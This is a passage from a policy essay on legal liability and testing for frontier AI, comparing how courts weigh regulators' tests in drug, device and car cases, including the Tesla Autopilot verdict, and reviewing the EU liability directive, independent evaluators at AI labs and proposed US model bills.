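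When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of the office's five units specialised in AI safety. In the United States, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it the following year. Measuring how long people take on fifty long tasks would have cost a tenth of that money at the prices in the benchmarks essay.

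Regulators have been slow as well. The AI Act called for the Code of Practice by May 2025, but the Commission published it that July, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. European standards bodies also missed an April 2025 deadline for technical standards on high-risk AI, a category that includes hiring software. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on those standards. The Code's two-month delay is short compared with litigation, but neither courts nor regulators have kept pace with the models.

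Thresholds based on computation go out of date even if nobody misses a deadline. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to reach the same level of ability. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25, far below the American thresholds. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only if its staff notice what the model can do.

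American policy has also changed with the president. In October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order when he took office in January 2025, and in June the department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later, Trump issued an order creating voluntary reviews. Courts have changed less, and still cite Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion about tugboats.

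Industry influence is harder to measure. Tech leaders opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A statute California adopted a year later lets developers write their own plans. These events don't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. An agency may also hesitate to criticise companies if it relies on them for voluntary access to their models.

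### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators gained much deeper access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains, but it can require some redactions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

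OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value of this access and the drawbacks of the redactions. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it data on training runs and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

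Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Under their agreement, METR could share its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against it. In a lawsuit, the opposing side could normally examine the material behind an expert's opinion. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it even with access to it.

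METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, less than four months after the date it covered. No lawsuit over a frontier model has produced a judgment about testing that quickly.

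Independence also depends on how an evaluator gets its money and its access. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But no American law requires Anthropic to give METR this much access, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Developers are also hard to compare, because each negotiates its own scope and redactions. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests and expert evaluators as well as access.

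Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain the unredacted METR report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give elected officials the evidence that Anthropic removed, and they could keep the commercially sensitive parts confidential. They would still need specialists to interpret the report, probably starting with the METR researchers who wrote it.

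## What happens in court when a product passed or failed a regulator's tests?

A person injured by a product can usually sue even if a regulator checked the product's testing years earlier. The court must decide how much the regulator's tests should count. American courts have often faced this question in cases about drugs, medical devices and cars. Failing a required test weighs heavily against a manufacturer, but passing one helps it only somewhat unless federal law blocks the lawsuit.

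### Failing a required test

Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence without further proof of carelessness. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights that New York law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo called the missing lights "negligence in itself", which counted against the widow's claim. Some states treat a breach only as evidence of carelessness, or let the defendant excuse it.

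Section 4 of the Restatement on product liability has a similar rule for designs and warnings. A product that breaks an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was supposed to reduce. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is similar, but it creates only a presumption that the product is defective, which the defendant can rebut.

The harm must be of the kind lawmakers meant the rule to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule's purpose was to stop disease from spreading.

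The breach must also have caused the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the jury could not infer carelessness from the missing licence, so the patient had to prove that the treatment itself was careless.

Both limits would help an AI developer that had skipped a required test. The frontier AI statutes in California and Illinois are about catastrophes, so the parents of one suicidal teenager could hardly rely on them. Victims of a large biological attack could, but they would have to show that the company would have prevented the attack if it had run the test.

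The victims would also face the difficulty that these statutes let an AI developer choose its own tests and write them into its framework, whereas New York's legislature itself had decided that buggies needed lights. Courts usually treat a company's breach of its internal rules as evidence of carelessness at most. The victims could reply that the legislature made following the framework a legal duty. That seems the better argument where the framework promised a specific test, but a vague promise to "evaluate serious risks" would give a court little to enforce.

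### Passing a required test

Compliance with a safety standard is weaker evidence than breach of one. Under section 4, a jury may consider that a product met the government's standard but still find it defective. Safety standards are usually minimums. They can also be out of date or cover a different danger from the one that hurt the plaintiff.

According to a comment on section 4, compliance should settle the matter when the standard is recent and addresses the very design or warning in dispute, and the court is confident that the officials who wrote it were thorough and expert. Few standards meet all these conditions.

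Some legislatures have given compliance more weight. Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it met a mandatory safety rule aimed at the type of harm that occurred, though the plaintiff can rebut this. In 1996, Michigan barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs unless the company had withheld information from the agency or bribed officials. It repealed that law in 2023.

The Ford Pinto case illustrates why courts hesitate to treat compliance as a complete defence. When Ford built the 1972 Pinto, regulators had proposed a standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes, but none was in force. Ford's own tests showed that prototypes leaked badly when hit from behind at 21 miles per hour. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy severely burned in a rear-end crash. If the lack of a federal rule had protected Ford,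 the company could have ignored its test results until a standard took effect.

### Medical devices

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. Judges can also infer preemption if a company could not obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. Since a jury's verdict enforces a duty under state law, preemption can block a lawsuit as well as a state regulation.

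A clause in the medical device statute expressly bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal requirements for a device. The Supreme Court has read this clause differently depending on how closely the FDA examined the device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let a woman sue the maker of her pacemaker after it failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Court reasoned that this kind of review compares a device with an older one and doesn't establish that either is safe.

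Charles Riegel lost a similar case after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during heart surgery. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held, eight to one, that federal law blocked the Riegels' claims. Justice Scalia wrote that a jury sees the person the device injured, but the patients it helped are not represented in court.

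Sharkey (2024) notes in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on full approval of a medical device, compared with 20 hours on the lighter review. The extra work includes weighing the device's benefits against its dangers, so a jury that later condemned the design would be reconsidering a decision the FDA had already made with more evidence.

Even after *Riegel*, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements, for example by building the device differently from the approved design, and state law provides a matching claim. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court barred suits claiming that a company lied to the FDA to get its product cleared, and left the FDA to punish such fraud. This is a serious gap for any system based on test results, because officials may not discover that they received misleading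 data.

In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that could have caused serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 71% of these devices through its lighter review and had fully approved 19%. Some dangerous devices therefore pass even the stricter review, and after *Riegel* the people they injure usually can't sue over the design. The figures don't show that full approval makes devices safer, since far more devices go through the lighter review.

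### Drugs and the lesson of Vioxx

Prescription drugs go through more testing than most devices, yet people can usually sue over them. Congress never enacted an express preemption clause for them, and a brand-name manufacturer can strengthen its warnings without waiting for FDA approval.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against a drug maker whose warning label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a safer intravenous drip instead, and a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that it could not satisfy both the jury and the FDA. The Court disagreed, six to three, because Wyeth could have added a stronger warning on its own and had no clear evidence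 that the FDA would have rejected it. The trial judge had found that neither the agency nor the company gave more than passing attention to the choice between injection and drip.

The Court also refused to defer to the FDA's statement, in a 2006 document, that its labelling decisions overrode state lawsuits. It looked instead at whether the FDA had dealt with this danger. *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) made the test more exact. A manufacturer has to show a judge, rather than a jury, that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA told it that it would not approve the warning.

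Manufacturers of generic drugs are in a different position because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court blocked claims that they should have given better warnings. The distinction seems harsh to patients, who may not know which version the pharmacist gave them, but it makes sense if liability depends on whether the company could legally have made its product safer.

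Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how much a regulator can miss. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. The following year, a large trial of its effects on the stomach found that patients taking it had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002. In September 2004, a trial against a placebo found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and Merck withdrew the drug.

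Tens of thousands of people sued. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, largely because it is hard to prove what caused one person's heart attack, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal (2008) studied internal documents produced in discovery and reported in *JAMA*, a medical journal, that Merck had combined two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems in an April 2001 analysis. Merck's analysis counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. A few months later, Merck gave the FDA figures calculated by a different method, which showed a much smaller gap. Merck disputed the criticism.

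The litigation therefore helped people understand the failure by revealing much about what Merck knew and how it reported its results. But clinical trials revealed the drug's danger to the heart, and Merck had withdrawn Vioxx before most of the suits began. Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order new studies and label changes after approval, which was more likely than the suits to prevent another such failure.

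### Cars

Car manufacturers in the United States certify that their own cars meet safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). No official approves a new model, but NHTSA can buy cars to test and can order recalls. Under the federal statute, complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from liability under judge-made law.

Even so, the Supreme Court blocked a suit in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems, because the government wanted a mix of systems and a gradual introduction of airbags. The Court held, five to four, that a jury could not effectively require airbags in every car when regulators had decided against requiring them.

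*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar but had the opposite outcome. A minivan passenger died wearing a lap belt in a seat where the rules allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt. This time the regulators had allowed the choice because they thought requiring shoulder belts in those seats would not be worth the cost, not because they had a policy of preserving it. The Court unanimously let the family sue, because almost every safety standard reflects some judgment about cost, and treating each one as a maximum would eliminate most lawsuits.

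A decision not to regulate usually blocks even fewer claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman who fell overboard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and declined to require them. The Court unanimously let the family argue that the motor should have had one, because the Coast Guard had not decided that boats should go without guards.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

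The best recent example of a jury demanding more than a regulator did is a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed but needs constant supervision. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee had pressed the accelerator, bringing the car to 62 miles per hour, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. It hit the Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

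Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two main complaints about the design: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, and it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. An inattentive driver received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver put the car into park and back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash.

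The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, had already identified both problems. After a fatal crash in 2016, it recommended that manufacturers restrict systems like Autopilot to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond. Tesla says that NHTSA, which can order changes, rejected the recommendations. NHTSA later investigated Autopilot and concluded that its controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla began a recall in December 2023, more than four years after the crash in this case. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that the recall's remedy would probably have prevented that crash.

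Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule out punitive damages, partly because its car had met government and industry standards. A Florida appeals court had accepted that argument in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), describing the system as "state-of-the-art". Bloom declined to follow that decision. The plaintiffs in her case had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it, as other manufacturers had. They also had a German survey commissioned by Tesla, in which 47 of the 675 drivers thought that the car could drive itself.

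In August 2025, the jury set compensation at $129 million and put a third of the blame on Tesla, which made its share about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

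Tesla has appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight. Location limits on Autopilot and cameras that monitor drivers were not standard at the time, and the Chamber says that engineers and safety regulators should make such design choices. It also fears that Tesla would have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance, which would discourage companies from introducing features that save lives.

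The fear about innovation is reasonable, but the complaint about hindsight is weak, because the NTSB had recommended both kinds of safeguard before McGee bought the car. Judge Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* weakens the appeal to industry custom. Compliance also proves little, because no federal standard specified how a driver-assistance system should monitor its driver. Passing every required test doesn't show that a product is safe in ways the tests didn't cover.

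The Chamber has a better argument about the size of the award. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million. Using only Tesla's share would have lowered the limit to $127.7 million, well below the jury's $200 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending; its latest entry is from July 2026.

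If the verdict survives, it will give carmakers a much stronger financial reason to fix known dangers than federal fines, which apply only if a company breaks a rule. The Chamber's brief cites a maximum federal penalty of $105 million for a related series of violations, less than half of what the jury told Tesla to pay for one crash.

One verdict doesn't give other carmakers a rule to follow, though. The jury did not specify how often a system should check on the driver or how long a strikeout should last. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking, and Tesla has settled other suits before trial. One was over a 2023 crash in which the driver of a Model S using Autopilot died when the car hit a fire engine. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms of that settlement are confidential.

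### Sharkey's argument from the FDA

Sharkey draws a general rule from the experience with drugs and devices. A court should ask what the agency knew and decided about the particular risk in the lawsuit. If the agency considered the evidence and accepted the risk, federal law should block the suit. If the suit is based on evidence of a risk that the agency never considered, the suit should proceed. Sharkey calls this the "agency reference" model, because courts would seek the agency's own account of what it had reviewed.

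The reason for letting suits continue is that they produce information. In *Wyeth*, which Sharkey quotes, the Supreme Court pointed out that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does. Once a suit reveals a new danger, the FDA can change the label for everyone, which a verdict for one patient can't do.

The rule would also reduce the "penalty for knowledge" that Wagner found in the chemical industry. Recall the developer that could only half repair a flaw and so skipped a $500,000 test, which would have raised its expected costs from $1 million to $2.25 million. Of the larger sum, $1.35 million came from victims using the test results to win their cases. Now suppose that the developer gives the results to an agency, which examines the remaining danger and accepts it. Federal law would then block those victims'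 suits, and the cost of testing would fall to $0.9 million:

$0.5 million for the test + $0.4 million in damages for flaws it misses = $0.9 million

The developer would now run the test. But the half-repaired flaw would still cause an expected $1.5 million of harm, and the victims would receive nothing. The bargain is good only if the agency can be trusted to reject dangers that aren't worth accepting. If it approves whatever companies submit, they can get immunity just by filing a report.

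Existing law follows Sharkey's rule only in part. *Wyeth*, *Albrecht* and *Williamson* fit it well. *Riegel* fits less well, because the medical device statute can block a claim about an approved design even when evidence of the danger emerged after approval. Under Sharkey's rule, companies would also gain less by deceiving regulators than they seem to under *Buckman*, because an agency can't have considered results it never saw.

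The argument assumes that lawsuits bring information out, but they often don't. Settlements can keep it secret, and companies resist discovery. In a suit over the death of a 19-year-old, a Florida family has accused Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over records of impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs relied heavily on findings by the NTSB and NHTSA, so government investigators helped the jury at least as much as the lawsuit helped the investigators.

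### What studies of other industries found

Economists have studied whether liability makes companies innovate less, which is related to testing but not the same. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, start with a simple economic model. A technology earns a profit of b, injures someone with probability r and costs the company H when it does. The company's effort to develop a new technology is

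x = (b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new) × H

A rise in H reduces the company's effort if the new technology is more dangerous than the old one, and increases it if the new technology is safer. Liability should therefore change what companies develop, and need not reduce innovation overall.

The evidence they review is broadly consistent with this. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984 and found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. Other differences between the companies could explain some of this correlation. Galasso and Luo also studied state laws from 1985 to 2005 that limited what patients could win from doctors for harms such as pain and suffering. The limits were associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents, probably because doctors with less to fear from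 lawsuits wanted fewer devices that reduce risk. The number of highest-quality patents did not fall.

Their study of medical implants found the opposite effect. Vitek, a manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, and DuPont's revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers left the market. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding the types in the litigation, with patents for other medical technologies whose suppliers had not faced such suits. The two groups had moved in parallel before 1990, but over the next five years implant patents fell substantially relative to the others. Congress eventually protected suppliers that had no part in designing, making, testing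 or selling the implants.

DuPont was in a similar position to a developer who gives away an open-weight model and earns nothing from the medical app that someone builds on it. The study is good evidence that fear of lawsuits can drive suppliers like DuPont out of a market, even if they would win in court. It doesn't show whether the remaining suppliers tested their materials more carefully.

Research on small aircraft measures safety more directly. A 1994 statute ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer sue took more care. This suggests that liability can make users less careful. But these planes had been built long before, so the study can't show how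 liability affects the testing of new designs.

None of these studies counted safety tests, and a company can file fewer patents while testing each product more thoroughly, or the reverse. The studies support careful limits on liability for distant suppliers, but they are little help in determining how much testing lawsuits produce.

### What carries over to frontier AI

A frontier model today is legally more like a car than a drug, because no American agency approves it. Unlike a carmaker, though, its developer doesn't certify it against a detailed federal standard. A developer whose model went through the federal government's voluntary review could tell a jury about it, but the review imposes no requirement that a state lawsuit could contradict. Under *Williamson* and *Sprietsma*, the review would probably not block a suit unless Congress said so, as some AI bills would.

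Compliance with the state laws would also be modest evidence. Even an Illinois audit, in which the auditor needn't judge whether the tests were good enough, is closer to the 20-hour review in *Lohr* than to the 1,200-hour review in *Riegel*. A favourable assessment under the EU's rules would deserve more weight, because officials there can question the quality of the evaluations.

Frequent updates to AI models make the comparison with drugs and devices harder. *Riegel* made sense partly because a manufacturer can't change an approved device in ways that affect its safety without the FDA's permission. Freezing a frontier model in the same way would delay security fixes as well as new features. The FDA has been working on this problem for medical AI. Sharkey reports that it had authorised 692 AI-enabled devices by October 2023, and at first approved only those whose algorithms did not change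 with use. In 2023 it outlined "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make, how it will make them and what risks they pose. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within it need no new submission.

A regulator could use similar plans for frontier models, with a list of tests to repeat after each kind of update. Sharkey argues that such light review should leave plenty of room for lawsuits, because officials would have approved the plan without examining every version. The reasoning in *Wyeth* supports leaving that room for lawsuits over hosted models, whose developers can fix a fault without anyone's permission. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

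A bigger obstacle is that a frontier model has too many uses for anyone to weigh them all. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so it can compare the benefits and dangers for a known group of patients. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but a court can still see which use the agency examined. Sharkey's rule can still work for frontier models because it applies to each risk separately. An agency's finding that a model gives little help with making pathogens might block a suit over that danger, but it would not affect a suit about a suicidal user.

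The rule also depends on tests good enough for a court to defer to, and frontier AI has no test as well established as a clinical trial. In the placebo trial of Vioxx, researchers could compare two similar groups and estimate how many extra heart attacks the drug caused. A red-teaming exercise can show that a safeguard fails, but seldom how often it will fail among millions of users. Until evaluators can estimate failure rates more reliably, an agency that accepted a risk would often be guessing its size, and courts would have good reason to treat its decision as evidence rather than as a bar to suing.

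Hosted models have one advantage over drugs, which is that their developers can find and fix failures quickly after release. Vioxx stayed on the market for more than five years, partly because heart attacks are common and no doctor could link them to the drug from a single patient. A developer that stores its users' conversations can search millions of them for a new kind of failure within days and correct it for everyone at once. Drug regulators' monitoring of products after release may therefore suit frontier AI better than their approval process.

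## How could courts and regulators share the work?

In the drug and car cases, judges had to decide after an injury how much a regulator's earlier work should count. Legislatures can settle much of that in advance by statute. They can, for example, tell courts how to use regulators' findings or change what a developer owes if it never looked for a danger. The European Union has gone furthest, with liability rules that start to apply on 9 December 2026.

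### Europe's liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Someone who sues under it must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

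The directive lists software as a product, so European courts won't need to decide whether a chatbot app is one, as Judge Conway did. DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice, reports that one of the directive's recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it commercially. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a university that publishes a research model.

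A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The developer of a hosted model therefore remains responsible for defects its updates introduce.

Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also make a company present its evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who receives thousands of pages of evaluation logs.

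The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Complying with a legal requirement excuses a manufacturer only if that requirement caused the defect, so passing a regulator's tests is not a defence in itself.

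The presumption about safety requirements lets a claimant use a regulator's rule to help prove their case, but its effect on frontier models is uncertain. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could argue that the developer had skipped evaluations required by Article 55 of the AI Act. The developer would reply that Article 55 governs the company's conduct and isn't a product safety requirement. Breaking a promise in the Code of Practice would be even weaker evidence, because signing the Code is voluntary.

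Developers may object more to another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove. The court must then presume the defect or link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Almost any case about a frontier model is technically complex, so a developer might pay for harm that its model didn't cause. But the claimant still has to show likelihood, and the developer is in the best position to prove otherwise because it has the model and usually the logs.

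The directive reduces a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of defects but doesn't remove it. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, so a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose and faces no penalty for that. But it can't use its own ignorance as a defence. It has to prove that the state of scientific knowledge, including knowledge gained after release if it still controls the product, made the defect impossible to discover. Member states may also remove this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

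The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If a criminal used a defective model to write a worm that ruined a family's laptop, the family could recover the laptop's full value from the developer, because a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A business could not recover for its office computers, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

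In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for that business to bring a claim based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault claims still depend on each country's own law.

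### A statute that tells courts what to examine

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would leave the decision to courts but specify which tests they should consider. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The bill would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It counts severe psychological harm among the dangers a developer should test for, so it would cover injuries to a single chatbot user as well as catastrophes.

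A court would have to consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The bill lists what that includes:

- evaluations of whether the model could contribute to serious harm
- adversarial testing by people with enough independence, skill, time and access
- tests for each high-risk field in which people will foreseeably use the model
- tests of human controls under realistic conditions, not only in a laboratory
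- records of methods, results and any decision to release despite known risks
- retesting after fine-tuning, a material gain in capability or a change in how the developer deploys the model

The court would weigh these factors, and a developer that misses one wouldn't automatically lose. A developer also couldn't win just by showing that it matched the state of the art or complied with regulations. It could run every kind of test on the list and still lose because a jury wanted more testing. This is the design's main weakness, but ordinary negligence law shares it and offers less guidance. A plaintiff like the radio host in *Walters v. OpenAI*, who had no evidence of reasonable practice, could use the statute as a starting point.

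Developers would have to keep evaluation results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. This goes further than the European rule. The records would have to show what testing the developer did, so a developer that did no testing would also have to explain why it had no records.

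The inference could change the decision of the developer that refused a $500,000 test because the results would help victims win. In that example, testing raised its expected costs to $2.25 million, whereas skipping the test cost $1 million, because victims without test results won 20% of $5 million in claims. Suppose that courts drew the inference only against developers that hadn't tested. Skipping would cost as much as testing once victims won 45% of the time:

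0.45 × $5 million = $2.25 million

The inference would therefore have to more than double the victims' chance of winning. That is plausible if their main difficulty is proving that the model was defective, but much less so if they can't prove that it caused their injuries, because the bill allows the inference only on the factors that show a defect.

The bill would also make it harder for developers to shift responsibility to others. It would void contracts that require an app maker to cover the developer's liability. A developer would no longer be considered the manufacturer if it could prove that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model wouldn't count as such an alteration if the developer should have known that releasing the weights would make their removal possible.

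The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a similar right to sue under federal law. It would cover AI systems in general and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government bring cases. It relies mainly on familiar product liability concepts, such as reasonable care in design and adequate warnings, rather than a list of evaluations for frontier models. It would therefore cover more products than the institute's bill but give frontier developers less guidance about what a court expects.

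The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball, 2025), would give courts much lighter instructions. It would have them consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to manage the system where it caused harm. Neither fact would create a presumption for or against liability. This would remind judges that the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or correct every copy, but it wouldn't specify how much testing such a developer should do before releasing the weights.

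### Protection for certified developers

Ball's other proposal would reward testing with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model. To qualify, a developer would volunteer for checks by a government-authorised private body and meet a heightened standard of care. Ball would authorise several bodies so that they could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A body could adopt a better test without waiting for a legislature to act.

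California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. The state attorney general would have designated the private bodies. An early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, and did not limit it to cases of customers' misuse, as Ball's plan does. The bill stalled that year. Connecticut's pilot scheme is more cautious, since it does not offer complete protection from liability.

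Competition between certifiers could lower standards, because developers choose the certifier and pay its fees. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that auditors in Illinois will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Bullock blames the state's lack of capacity to supervise auditors rather than the design of the audits.

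Supporters of certification reply that the government can revoke a bad certifier's licence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would require officials to revoke a licence if the certifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. Under Ball's plan, revocation would be a serious threat if the certifier's clients also lost their legal protection. But officials would first have to notice the problem, and the plan removes some of the lawsuits that might reveal it.

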